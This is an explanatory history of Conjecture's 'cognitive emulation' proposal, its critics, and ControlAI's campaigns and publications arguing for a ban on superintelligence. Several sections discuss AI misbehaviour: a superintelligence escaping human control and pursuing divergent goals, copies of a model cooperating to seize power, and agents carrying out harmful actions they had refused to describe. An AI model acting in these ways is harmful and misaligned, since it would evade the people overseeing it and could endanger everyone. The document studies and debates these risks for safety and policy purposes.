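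Conjecture intended its cognitive emulation systems to get humanity through a dangerous period, partly by speeding up research on how to align a superintelligence. It did not think people were inherently safe, or that human thinking would stay sound through endless self-improvement. It also accepted that a careless or malicious user of the systems could still cause a disaster.

### Chess and a supply contract

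Conjecture's shortest description of cognitive emulation was a system "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person, but a player cannot look at its network and follow the reasons for its moves. A program that played more like a human might detect that an opponent's knight cannot move without exposing the king, attack the knight with a pawn and then check the likely replies. An observer could follow this plan and see where it went wrong.

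A reader who played chess at a modest level doubted that people play like this. The reader looked only a few moves ahead, no further than they had as a beginner, and relied mostly on an intuition for good moves that came from practice and was impossible to explain. AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. Conjecture had conceded in a footnote that a lot of human intuition counts as Magic. A faithful emulation of a chess player would then contain a lot of Magic, and a program without any might play badly. The proposal needed systems that were both human-like and understandable, and the chess example suggests that these aims can conflict.

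Office work suits the idea better, because people often have to write down their reasons anyway. On a web page also called *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture described systems that show how they work in readable language and let users edit the method and correct mistakes. The company did not publish a full system of this kind, but an invented example shows how one might handle a task. A firm wants to leave a supply contract that costs £4,000 a month on 31 December, 18 months before it ends.

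1. A language model finds the clause on early termination and copies it out. An employee compares the copy with the contract.
2. The model extracts two terms from the clause: 90 days' notice, and a fee of 5% of the remaining value. The employee checks both against the copied text.
3. Ordinary code counts back 90 days from 31 December and gives 2 October as the last day for notice.
4. Ordinary code works out the fee. The remaining value is 18 × £4,000 = £72,000, and 5% of that is £3,600.
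5. The model drafts a letter to the supplier, and the employee reads it and sends it.

Only the first, second and last steps involve Magic, and the employee knows to check them. The program has no access to email, so it cannot send a bad letter by itself. If a chatbot had answered only "£3,600", the firm would have had to redo the work to check it.

But if an appendix extends the notice period to 120 days and the model overlooks it, the employee may approve every step and the date will still be wrong. Checking the steps works well for finding errors in what the system has written down, but poorly for finding omissions. It also takes time. An office with 10,000 such contracts would have to read 30,000 pieces of the model's work, and its staff would soon be tempted to approve them unread.

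### Objections to the proposal

Conjecture withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* asked for a concrete research path. One called the text a list of desirable properties, and another thought it sounded like a wish, since the alignment problem would be mostly solved if anyone knew how to build human-like systems without Magic. By mid-June, Conjecture had not answered these questions. This was consistent with its secrecy policy, but outsiders could not tell whether it had a method.

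Many readers doubted that such systems could compete. Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI was slower, and compared the gap to the one between AlphaZero and Deep Blue, an older and much weaker chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work. One reader recalled that researchers had tried to build AI from understandable parts before deep learning, with poor results. This reader expected a conventional system to be the first to give serious help with alignment, and dangerous systems to follow soon after, before CoEm could catch up.

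Another reader thought the project should have started seven years earlier. Someone replied that a rival effort to sequence the human genome had begun nearly seven years after the first, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. The comparison would support Conjecture's case only if its method were faster, but Conjecture had described its method as slower.

Probably the most important question about the plan was whether Conjecture expected lawmakers to ban ordinary large models, so that CoEm would not have to compete with them. Without a ban, a safer but weaker product can succeed only if customers choose it for its safety.

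Some readers saw little new in the proposal. Process-based supervision, an approach associated with the research non-profit Ought, already trained or checked a model on the steps it takes instead of only on its final answer. Conjecture had named Ought among its influences and took no credit for inventing the ideas, but it wanted a stronger guarantee. A model can write down steps that people approve of and still rely on reasoning it has not written down, and Conjecture wanted to limit everything the system could do. That would require some knowledge of what happened inside each component, and so would still depend on interpretability, though perhaps of smaller networks. One reader also warned that a system of many parts is not automatically easier to understand than a single network, and that designers have to show that each design is.

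"Human level" may also be a loose limit. People were bad at arithmetic until they had a positional number system, then became surprisingly good, so nobody knows what human thinking could achieve with better methods. Software can also run fast and in many copies. A thousand copies, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of thinking in one year. The group could go far beyond human limits even if each copy stayed within them, so Conjecture would have had to control speed and copying as well as how each system thought.

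Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, questioned the claim that people already know how to build safe and beneficial systems out of humans. He pointed to the companies racing to develop AGI, which were all run by humans. Conjecture itself regarded that race as intrinsically dangerous.

### The anonymous critique of June 2023

On 12 June 2023, two anonymous critics, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, published an assessment of Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The company had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture investors, and had grown from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22.

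The critics thought Conjecture had achieved too little. They rated most of its published research below the average machine-learning conference paper and considered some of the evidence cherry-picked. They preferred the work of Redwood Research, which had similar funding and, like Conjecture, hired mainly people new to machine-learning research. They could not judge cognitive emulation from the public information, and suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted researchers.

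Their most serious allegation was that Leahy and the company presented themselves differently to different audiences. They wrote that Conjecture had stressed products to investors and had exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when speaking to governments. Their sources had asked for confidentiality, so readers could not check the allegation and Conjecture could not easily answer it.

Other charges rested on public records. Leahy had announced in 2019 that a model he had built as a student replicated GPT-2. The critics compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Leahy's model scored 43.79 on a standard test, against 18.34 for the full GPT-2 and 29.41 for its smallest version. The critics acknowledged that Leahy had publicly admitted several errors, including letting test data mix with training data. They found the attempt impressive for an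 undergraduate but thought it showed a lack of care that he had not outgrown. They also blamed EleutherAI for its part in the rise of Stability AI, which had recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI and raised $100 million to build large models. Stability AI released most of these models openly.

About a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products, such as the transcription service Verbalize. The critics predicted that if one succeeded, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train leading models itself, which would add to the race, or pay for models from the companies it criticised. Investors owned about a third of the firm and the founders held most of the votes, so the critics proposed that control pass to an independent board if, for example, AGI seemed close. They first advised people not to work at Conjecture, but four days later softened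 this to a preference for most other AI safety organisations.

Conjecture's leaders called the article a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that the research had been weak and noted that they had already written this. They objected that most of the article came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with people who distributed grants for FTX's charitable fund. The critics replied that over 90% of the article came from public information and their own impressions.

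Conjecture then argued that the larger labs, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because of market pressure. It said that anyone who cared about the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and strongly oppose the organisations trying to build it. Conjecture's leaders publicly supported a ban almost three years before the company closed, while they were still working on a technical alternative. The critics answered that the faults of other labs did not remove their concerns about Conjecture.

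A commenter who had known several of the founders in EleutherAI's early days shared the frustration with the research and could not recommend the company based on what it had published. But the commenter, who disclosed being a friend of Leahy's, was unconvinced by the attack on his character. The commenter also thought outside experts should review cognitive emulation, because Conjecture seemed to be attempting cognitive science entirely by itself.

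Another commenter had heard from current and former staff that Leahy told investors openly that he wanted to reduce extinction risk. The critics stood by their own sources, and the public evidence does not show who is right. A researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Leahy knew the field well enough to advise governments, since perhaps only ten people were clearly more expert.

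The charge of weak research has better support, because the company, a friend of its chief executive and its critics broadly agreed with it. Some commenters defended Conjecture's approach, arguing that a lab betting on rare breakthroughs will publish many failures and that Conjecture had labelled most of its reports as preliminary. The critics asked how else anyone should judge a team of twenty with $10 million. The later success of sparse autoencoders partly supports the defenders, although Conjecture had by then dropped the research direction that produced them.

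### The roadmap for cognitive software

Conjecture continued to work on cognitive emulation, mostly out of public view. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) made cognitive emulation the last of five stages in a plan for 2025 and beyond. Leahy and Alfour used "cognitive software" to mean programs for jobs that someone could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but that ordinary code cannot do. Sorting customers' complaints by how upset they sound would be an example.

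Leahy and Alfour compared AI development to work on the main product of the database company Oracle. According to a former employee, its code had become so tangled that nobody understood all of it, and every change required millions of tests that took days to run. They thought AI was in a worse state, because a neural network has no readable code and developers cannot test its parts separately. Engineers usually have to understand a machine better before they can make it much more powerful, but AI developers can make a model more capable just by adding data and computing power.

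The first stage was Tactics, an online platform on which a programmer could turn a one-line instruction to a language model into a working web service. Conjecture's researchers had found that they lost more time to databases and other routine infrastructure than to difficult research questions. The second stage was CTAC, a programming language that mixed ordinary code with requests to language models. It borrowed from Ltac, a language for directing the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step in a proof and, if the step fails, returns the proof to its previous state. A customer-service program could use a similar command to discard a draft that cites a nonexistent order, along with anything it had recorded based on that draft. Early versions of Tactics and CTAC were already available.

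In the third stage, many small programs would work together. This stage was based on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and storing them for reuse. Voyager gains new skills without a stronger language model, and people can read each stored program. But its collection grew messy, with a program called "mineFiveCoalOresV2" alongside a sensible one for making a chest.

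To control such a collection, Leahy and Alfour wanted people to be able to review a program before it runs, pause it while it runs, and afterwards examine a record of what it did. With the supply contract, a manager could check beforehand that the program had no access to email, stop it if it opened an unrelated file, and later trace the wrong date to the appendix it had missed. This was far more concrete than the 2023 proposal, but it still left the language model itself as a black box.

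The fourth stage was meant to deal with that. Conjecture wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what else the model concluded from it. Ideally, it would have started with a model that had learned the patterns of language but no facts. That was too expensive, so the company experimented with training existing models further. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but gave no results.

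Cognitive emulation came fifth. The aim was to turn the methods of human experts, such as the techniques mathematicians pass on to one another for difficult proofs, into programs that others could reuse. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had a lot to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but that this would "have to wait for another day". Almost two years after the proposal, they had still not publicly answered the main question readers had about it.

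Leahy and Alfour answered the question about competition in the roadmap by writing that the whole plan assumed humanity would choose "to not go straight for ASI". They referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan, for how that might work. Cognitive emulation therefore depended on governments or developers holding back the more powerful alternative. The critics' commercial prediction also came partly true. Tactics let users switch between models from different providers, so Conjecture was building its product around other companies' models.

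One reader of the LessWrong version, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, complained that Conjecture had "lost the plot". The reader had valued the company's focus on the danger that AI could kill everyone, and saw the essay as a rant about AI-generated art and useful coding tools. The essay opens by warning that AI could replace all of humanity, which people would be unlikely to survive, but it spends much more space on fake pictures of baby peacocks, social media and bad software. A reader could reasonably wonder which problem the company was now trying to solve.

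Over the next two weeks, Conjecture published tutorials on using Tactics to build a simple text game and a copy of the online game Infinite Craft. These projects were far less ambitious than the systems of 2023 that were supposed to speed up alignment research, though they were only introductory exercises.

Leahy announced the company's closure in March 2026, in "Conjecture: A Retrospective". He would campaign at ControlAI for the restriction on superintelligence that the roadmap had assumed.

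## The first policy campaigns and the founding of ControlAI, 2023 and early 2024

### Two open letters

In March 2023, a month after Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, Leahy signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Fortune (2023) named him and Elon Musk among more than 1,100 early signatories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a six-month pause, verifiable by outsiders, in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

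The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. Most signatories had no part in writing the letter and first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Leahy's signature therefore shows that he backed the request, though he might have chosen different terms.

In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Decoder's *Existential risk* listed him with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The pause letter had asked these companies to halt some of their work, but the statement did not commit its signatories to any action. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and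 to see how many others shared them. That autumn, ControlAI cited the executives' signatures as evidence that the companies recognised the danger.

### Advice to the UK Taskforce

The British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 to work on AI safety. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gives the taskforce's initial budget as £100 million. Hogarth, the investor chosen to lead it, had called that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI".

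Andrea Miotti, then at Conjecture, advised the new taskforce that July in Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023). He wanted it to hold private briefings for members of both houses of Parliament and senior civil servants, and to run a public dashboard like the one Britain had used for COVID-19. The dashboard would show each leading developer's estimate of the chance that its AI would cause human extinction. If a company refused to answer, officials could leave the entry blank or fill in their best guess.

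Miotti also warned the Taskforce not to certify a model as safe just because it had passed tests. A tester who tries a thousand prompts still can't know what other prompts would reveal. He wanted officials to be able to end a training run midway, because a finished model can leak or be stolen even if its developer never releases it.

Miotti's proposal included two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, developers would face audits and closer monitoring. Above the higher one, the government would prohibit training by default, though it might relax the rule if developers could show that they could predict and control their systems. A LessWrong reader praised *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* as better than most government output, apparently mistaking his proposals for official policy.

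### One laboratory for the whole world

Miotti and two co-authors worked out the international side of this plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. The countries that signed its founding treaty would forbid anyone else to develop it. The three argued that governments control biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one, and that an AI system might gain dangerous abilities during training, before any inspector tested it.

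The moratorium would apply to training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. A thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that limit in about 29 days. Cloud-computing companies already track how much computing their customers use in order to bill them, so governments could require them to block runs above the limit. Signatories would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that did not sign. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that the limit would have to fall as training methods improved, and that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure.

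MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones. If not, it would stop and wait for a scientific advance. Its first products would be narrow systems, such as tools for medical research, with general-purpose systems coming later. All member states would share the benefits. The staff would work under strict secrecy on computers isolated from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

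According to a footnote, safer designs such as cognitive emulation cannot compete with conventional models that are given more computation. By October, then, Miotti was publicly proposing ways for governments to restrict the large models that Conjecture's own systems could not match.

MAGIC was stricter towards companies than the superintelligence ban ControlAI later sought, but more permissive towards governments. It would have stopped companies from training anything much larger than the ChatGPT of the time, whereas a superintelligence ban would let them keep improving their chatbots. But MAGIC's own scientists could have worked towards AI that automated much of the economy, and the proposal set no upper limit on what they could build. Its aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". ControlAI's current demand that nobody create superintelligence would also apply to an international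 laboratory.

The advantage of a monopoly is that countries get something for joining. But it requires the world to trust that one institution, created to make progress, will stop when it cannot prove that the next step is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree to any of this. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later plan for international control of computing resources, builds on the idea.

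### The dispute over candour

On 24 October 2023, Leahy and Alfour published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", an attack on many of their own allies. The two had discussed a halt to AGI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and kept hearing that a halt would be best but was not going to happen. The people they spoke to thought it better to ask for something achievable and avoid extreme-sounding demands that would damage their credibility.

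Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive. They also thought it was bad strategy, because politicians judge which ideas are respectable partly by what experts are willing to say. If fifty experts privately want a halt and each waits for the others to speak first, each sees forty-nine silent colleagues and concludes that the idea is too extreme to mention.

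Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's voluntary plan to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as the models grow more powerful. Anthropic had adopted one, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested models, had called the approach a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The two wrote that some supporters of these policies privately wanted all AGI progress to stop, and that opponents of a halt used those supporters' public position to dismiss the idea. They singled out Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, for his silence. They named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, as the clearest exceptions.

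Leahy and Alfour wanted ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world AGI progress would stop, and that continuing carried a more than 10% risk that everyone would die. Safety staff at the laboratories could then repeat the message, and everyone who agreed could work openly against the developers that kept racing. They accepted that people who spoke out would lose influence at first.

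Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he expected governments to want clearer evidence before they accepted the drawbacks.

Another commenter gave the best defence of moderate demands, arguing that a person might sincerely prefer them. The commenter put the chance of catastrophe at 35%, or 25% if the American president ordered a pause in scaling in 2024. A well-designed law that created a regulator to enforce something like responsible scaling policies would reduce it to 5%, and a strong international halt of ten years or more, including chip production, to 3%. On these figures, regulation achieves 30 of the full halt's 32 percentage points of risk reduction and is far easier to win. Someone who believes these estimates can campaign for regulation without concealing anything.

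The pause scores badly because chips and algorithms would keep improving while the laboratories waited, so the first training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. The commenter called the numbers "not well considered". The 5% figure also depended on Congress passing a good law in 2024, which it did not do. Still, the argument shows that Leahy and Alfour had treated a disagreement about policy partly as a failure of honesty.

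Another objection was tactical. One reader said they would happily press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but thought a generic pause was a bad policy to ask real governments for. They thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying the danger was real, and that pressure on scientists to endorse shrinking the economy had harmed it.

Leahy and Alfour had defenders too. One asked what would make a company stop under a scaling policy, since it could always argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Another, who had interviewed people working on AI policy, believed that many of them worried more about AI taking over but stressed AI-designed bioweapons because that risk was easier to defend in a meeting. This commenter did not call that lying, but feared that officials would never hear a serious warning from the people best placed to give one. A participant in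 *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong discussion, had held views much like Leahy and Alfour's but grew more sympathetic to government insiders after moving to Washington.

Readers also disputed the definition of lying. One took iron supplements once a week and seldom mentioned it, which predictably left people with a false belief but did not deceive them in any sense that matters. Alfour returned to the subject in *On Lies and Liars*, where he was disappointed that people had answered that lies of omission are not lies. The iron example shows that he needed a narrower rule, perhaps one limited to people whose advice others rely on. Several commenters on both sides came close to such a rule when they agreed that organisations should generally say what they would ideally want as well as what they are currently asking for.

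### ControlAI at the Bletchley summit

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the organisation's founding to October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its immediate aim was to stop the summit from endorsing responsible scaling policies. ControlAI was closely tied to Conjecture; Miotti listed both as his affiliations on ControlAI's policy paper for the summit.

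*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argued that scaling policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor has to show it will be safe, but under a scaling policy an AI developer may continue until testers show that a model is dangerous. The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, and can drop its policy if it thinks a rival is behaving recklessly. Even if a test found a dangerous ability, nobody had a reliable way to remove it.

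Miotti and Wasil instead wanted MAGIC and its limit on computation, with a lower threshold above which companies would have to prove their systems safe. They hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year. They also proposed a government "kill switch", with regular drills such as having ChatGPT taken offline for a few minutes.

ControlAI campaigned in London and commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters, which found that 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. Support for a global ban on AI smarter than humans was lower, at 60%, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*. A poll that campaigners pay for deserves some caution, but this one shows that ControlAI was testing public opinion on a ban in its first month.

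ControlAI says it put AI on British front pages, reversed the planned endorsement of scaling policies and kept them out of the summit's communiqué. It also says the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to use the term when asked. ControlAI may have contributed to the omission, but only its own account supports the claim, and a text that 28 countries had to agree on could have left out a contested policy for many reasons.

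*Taking control* had said before the summit that an "adequate" one would recognise extinction risk from continued development and agree in principle to limit scaling. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, the countries acknowledged shared risks and promised to cooperate on research and mitigation, but took no clear steps towards regulation. Although ControlAI may have prevented an outcome it opposed, it did not get the agreement it wanted.

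### The campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI next campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, from the European Union's AI Act. In December 2023 it turned to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated voices, images or videos of people who have not consented to them. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) proposed making it a crime to create or spread deepfakes, and holding AI developers and the companies that offer their models liable. A developer would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to stop its model from producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, and that users could not easily get around those steps.

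ControlAI says in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that 64 British legislators backed its policy. It also drafted bills for Britain and the United States and led a coalition made up mainly of groups from outside the AI risk field. Cumming reported in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (August 2024) that the singer Annie Lennox had joined the campaign. An open letter from February 2024 has the same title as ControlAI's policy, but Claims Journal's *'AI Godfather', Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024) credits the letter to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley.

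Leahy explained the choice of subject in January 2024, in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. Nearly everyone agrees that deepfakes are bad, so politicians could start there. He saw deepfakes and AGI as examples of the same problem, in which developers release a technology and other people bear the harm. A law that made developers liable for deepfakes would establish that governments can act against the makers of an AI system as well as its users.

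A campaign against deepfakes does not fit ControlAI's later strategy. *How to Help* describes a plan to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then persuade governments to adopt them. A deepfake law advances neither part of this plan, because a developer could block every sexual or fraudulent image and still train a superintelligence, and a legislator could support the law without ever having heard of extinction risk.

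The campaign also fits poorly with the essay on candour that Leahy and Alfour had published only weeks before. Leahy met the essay's standard when he told TIME that deepfakes were a first step and, in the same interview, called for an international moratorium on the largest training runs. But ControlAI's policy paper, which discusses fraud and sexual imagery at length, does not mention extinction, the danger ControlAI considered most urgent.

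## The Compendium and A Narrow Path: the written case for a ban

In October 2024, two months before Conjecture's roadmap for cognitive software, people at Conjecture and ControlAI published two texts that together make the case for a ban. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, explains to readers with no knowledge of AI why the race to AGI could end in human extinction. *A Narrow Path*, by ControlAI's staff, proposes laws and institutions that would prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years.

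Leahy and colleagues acknowledged that most of their points were familiar, but thought nobody had collected them in one place. Their argument starts with how developers make AI systems and ends with what governments should do.

### Systems that developers grow

Developers write only the procedure that trains a language model, and nobody can yet use the resulting parameters to predict everything the model will do. Leahy discussed this idea, that AI is "grown, not written", in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*.

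The Compendium concludes that developers can make a model more powerful without understanding it any better, a conclusion the roadmap also reached two months later. The Compendium calls the usual fixes for a model's faults, such as training on human ratings, "Whack-A-Mole", because they teach the model not to show a fault but may leave the cause in place.

A LessWrong reader objected that such training does generalise in practice. A researcher replied by citing three recent studies of AI agents, one of them his own, in which models that would not explain how to do something harmful would often do it once they had the tools. But another reader noted that one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had still refused in 85% of cases, and suspected that the others had not understood the consequences of their actions. The exchange supports a weaker claim than "Whack-A-Mole" suggests, namely that safety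 training works to a considerable extent but developers cannot tell in advance where it will fail.

### From rising scores to superintelligence

No accepted theory of intelligence predicts how far this way of building AI can go, so Leahy and colleagues rely on AI's record of passing one human benchmark after another. They reason that an AI able to do everything a person can do at a computer could also do AI research, and could then build better successors faster than people could. They think going from a system about as smart as humanity to one beyond all human science might take only weeks or months.

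The missing theory also weakens the argument, because without knowing what intelligence requires, nobody can know that more chips will supply it. The authors reply that without a theory, the trend is the best evidence anyone has. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but it gives little evidence of how fast AI will advance. One reader thought a sudden jump after AGI was possible but was very unsure of it.

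The trend has continued since then. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later models are much stronger. The related claim that progress depends on resources and not on insights has held up less well. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length before they answer, which was partly a new idea.

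Readers also found mistakes in the figures. The Compendium named electricity as the most likely limit on growth, and said that a data centre that trains AI can use as much electricity as 1,000 American households. A reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 chips draws about 150 megawatts. An average household uses 1.23 kilowatts, so the cluster matches roughly 120,000 households. The lower figure probably comes from confusing a data centre's continuous demand with the total energy for training one model.

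In another passage, they compared the $43,000 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 in 2024, but the $20 model was a much smaller version. The same reader put the 2024 cost of the full model at $250, which makes the fall in price about 170-fold instead of more than 2,000-fold. They called their text a living document, admitted the mistake about GPT-2 and promised to check the electricity figure, though neither error affects the conclusion.

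### From loss of control to extinction

Most of the case depends on the claim that people could not control a superintelligence and could die out as a result. If that claim is false, the earlier points describe a strange but useful technology, and the race to build it is ordinary competition.

Leahy and colleagues begin by observing that "powerful entities control weaker ones". They add that as AI systems gain power and autonomy, they will pursue goals that diverge from human goals. People have wiped out many animal species without meaning to, and a superintelligence might reshape the world with as little concern for people. The short text on the front page of *The Compendium* warns more bluntly that it would be "game over" if companies built AIs that outsmart humanity.

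Several readers objected to the comparison with animals. One pointed out that as people became more knowledgeable, they also created nature reserves, and that they are now trying to bring back the mammoth. Another argued that the more powerful party is not always in control. Generals command far more force than the politicians they obey, yet most countries do not have constant coups, and a small person can drive a large truck. This reader suggested that a powerful AI might likewise have a "cockpit" from which people could steer it.

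Someone replied that American generals cannot stage a coup because a coup takes many people, most of whom would report the plan. This raised the question of why a billion copies of an AI would not have the same trouble. The best answer was that copies of one model share nearly the same values, so they could cooperate far more easily than soldiers.

One participant still expected AIs to gain power mostly by lawful means, through existing institutions. Others were not reassured. They argued that once AI labour costs less than human labour, the owners of AI would have no economic reason to trade with most people, though they might still want those people's land. People would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI, or of the AI itself.

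The most damaging objection was that the text leaves out a necessary argument. It explains why a very powerful and indifferent system would be deadly, but today's chatbots already know a lot about human values and mostly act on them. Readers wanted to know why such a system would become indifferent as it grew more powerful, or why small differences in values should do far more harm at a larger scale. One reader who accepted much of the rest asked the authors to state openly that they had no detailed argument for extinction. They replied that several people had made this complaint, very technical readers more often than others, and that they were improving the section.

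Leahy and colleagues could partly fill the gap with their own account of how developers grow AI. If nobody can inspect what a model has learned, nobody can confirm that its values differ only slightly from human ones. Developers therefore cannot rule out extinction, though this does not show that it is likely. That may be enough to justify a ban. One critic of the animal comparison argued that Leahy and colleagues do not have to prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and could argue instead that it would take power from people and might have reasons to kill them.

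Public debate later turned to this question of probability. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it spread widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had learned from the episode that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These numbers are personal judgements, not measurements, but even a 10% chance would justify extraordinary precautions if that estimate were roughly right.

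### How much work alignment would take

Leahy and colleagues argue that aligning a superintelligence would require people to work out what they want, reconcile the values of different cultures and religions, and predict the consequences of the system's actions. They think this would take "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs" and billions or trillions of dollars, and that there is probably too little time. They conclude that developers should not build AGI now and hope to fix the problems on the way.

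One reader doubted that anyone had to settle moral disagreements before aligning an AI. Countries live with such disagreements under constitutions, which set out how to resolve disputes and amend the rules, and developers could align an AI to a constitution too. This would make the problem smaller, but they would still need a reliable way to make the AI follow the constitution when it could get away with breaking it.

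A more serious challenge is that AI systems may do much of the alignment research themselves. Leahy and colleagues answer that people would have to check the results, which they liken to "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins". A sceptical reader thought the gap in ability would be much smaller at any given time, more like smart scientists reviewing the work of slightly smarter ones, who would have to show all their unfinished thinking and pass tests in extreme situations.

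Which picture is right depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If several years separate AI that matches human researchers from AI that far exceeds them, people could use each generation to help check the next. They could not do this if the gap were only a few weeks, and the authors' comparison would then be fair. This argument for a ban therefore depends on the transition being fast, and the authors offer little direct evidence that it would be.

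### Motives in the race

The last part of the argument is that the companies will not stop by themselves. According to Leahy and colleagues, they are racing because they believe AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. A company that believes this cannot slow down without handing that power to a rival, so restraint has to come from outside.

The authors sort the people in the race by what they want:

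- Utopists, who include the founders of the leading AI companies, want to build AGI first so that they can bring about the future they think best.
- Big Tech companies began by backing the utopists and want to keep their own power.
- Accelerationists believe that faster technological progress is good in itself.
- Zealots think a superior AI should inherit the world from humanity.
- Opportunists follow the money and the excitement.

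This matters for policy because a fine or a tax might persuade an opportunist to leave the field, but would do little to deter someone who expects to bring about a utopia. Conjecture had made the same point about motives in its 2023 reply to its anonymous critics. But motives are hard to establish from outside, and a large company employs people with many different ones.

The treatment of Anthropic shows the risk. Leahy and colleagues quoted the company as saying that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and accused it of contradicting itself by releasing a leading model. A reader looked up the passage and found that it was about publishing research. Anthropic went on to explain there that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and released one later, when the gap to other public models was smaller. Leahy and colleagues could still have argued that the release fuelled the race,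 but the shortened quotation made the company look less consistent than it was.

The Compendium is nearly as critical of safety researchers who work with the companies. It says that many safety and governance efforts have been "co-opted by the very actors racing to AGI". It repeats Leahy's 2023 charge that interpretability research can speed up the race, and dismisses scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided, as a way of making chatbots easier to sell. One reader called this part poorly argued because it did not explain how interpretability would speed up the race and treated a very broad set of methods as one.

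Leahy and colleagues also call the companies' scaling policies reactive. The same reader objected that these policies define a dangerous level of ability before any model reaches it. *The Compendium* gives its best answer elsewhere: a company can amend its own policy as it sees fit, and no government enforces it, so even a policy that plans ahead may not bind the company.

Governments have their own reasons to race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, American officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country that built it, so the United States had to get there before China. Leahy and colleagues share much of this picture but draw the opposite conclusion, because they think nobody would control the result. An official who accepts their forecasts but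 doubts the danger of losing control therefore has a reason to build AGI faster.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos on AI written by people who warn of extinction, by accelerationists, and by critical scholars who stress present harms rooted in inequality. Which of these stories a government accepts affects what it regulates. A ministry persuaded by the warnings of extinction would probably start with the largest training runs, while one persuaded by the critical scholars might start with software that screens job applicants.

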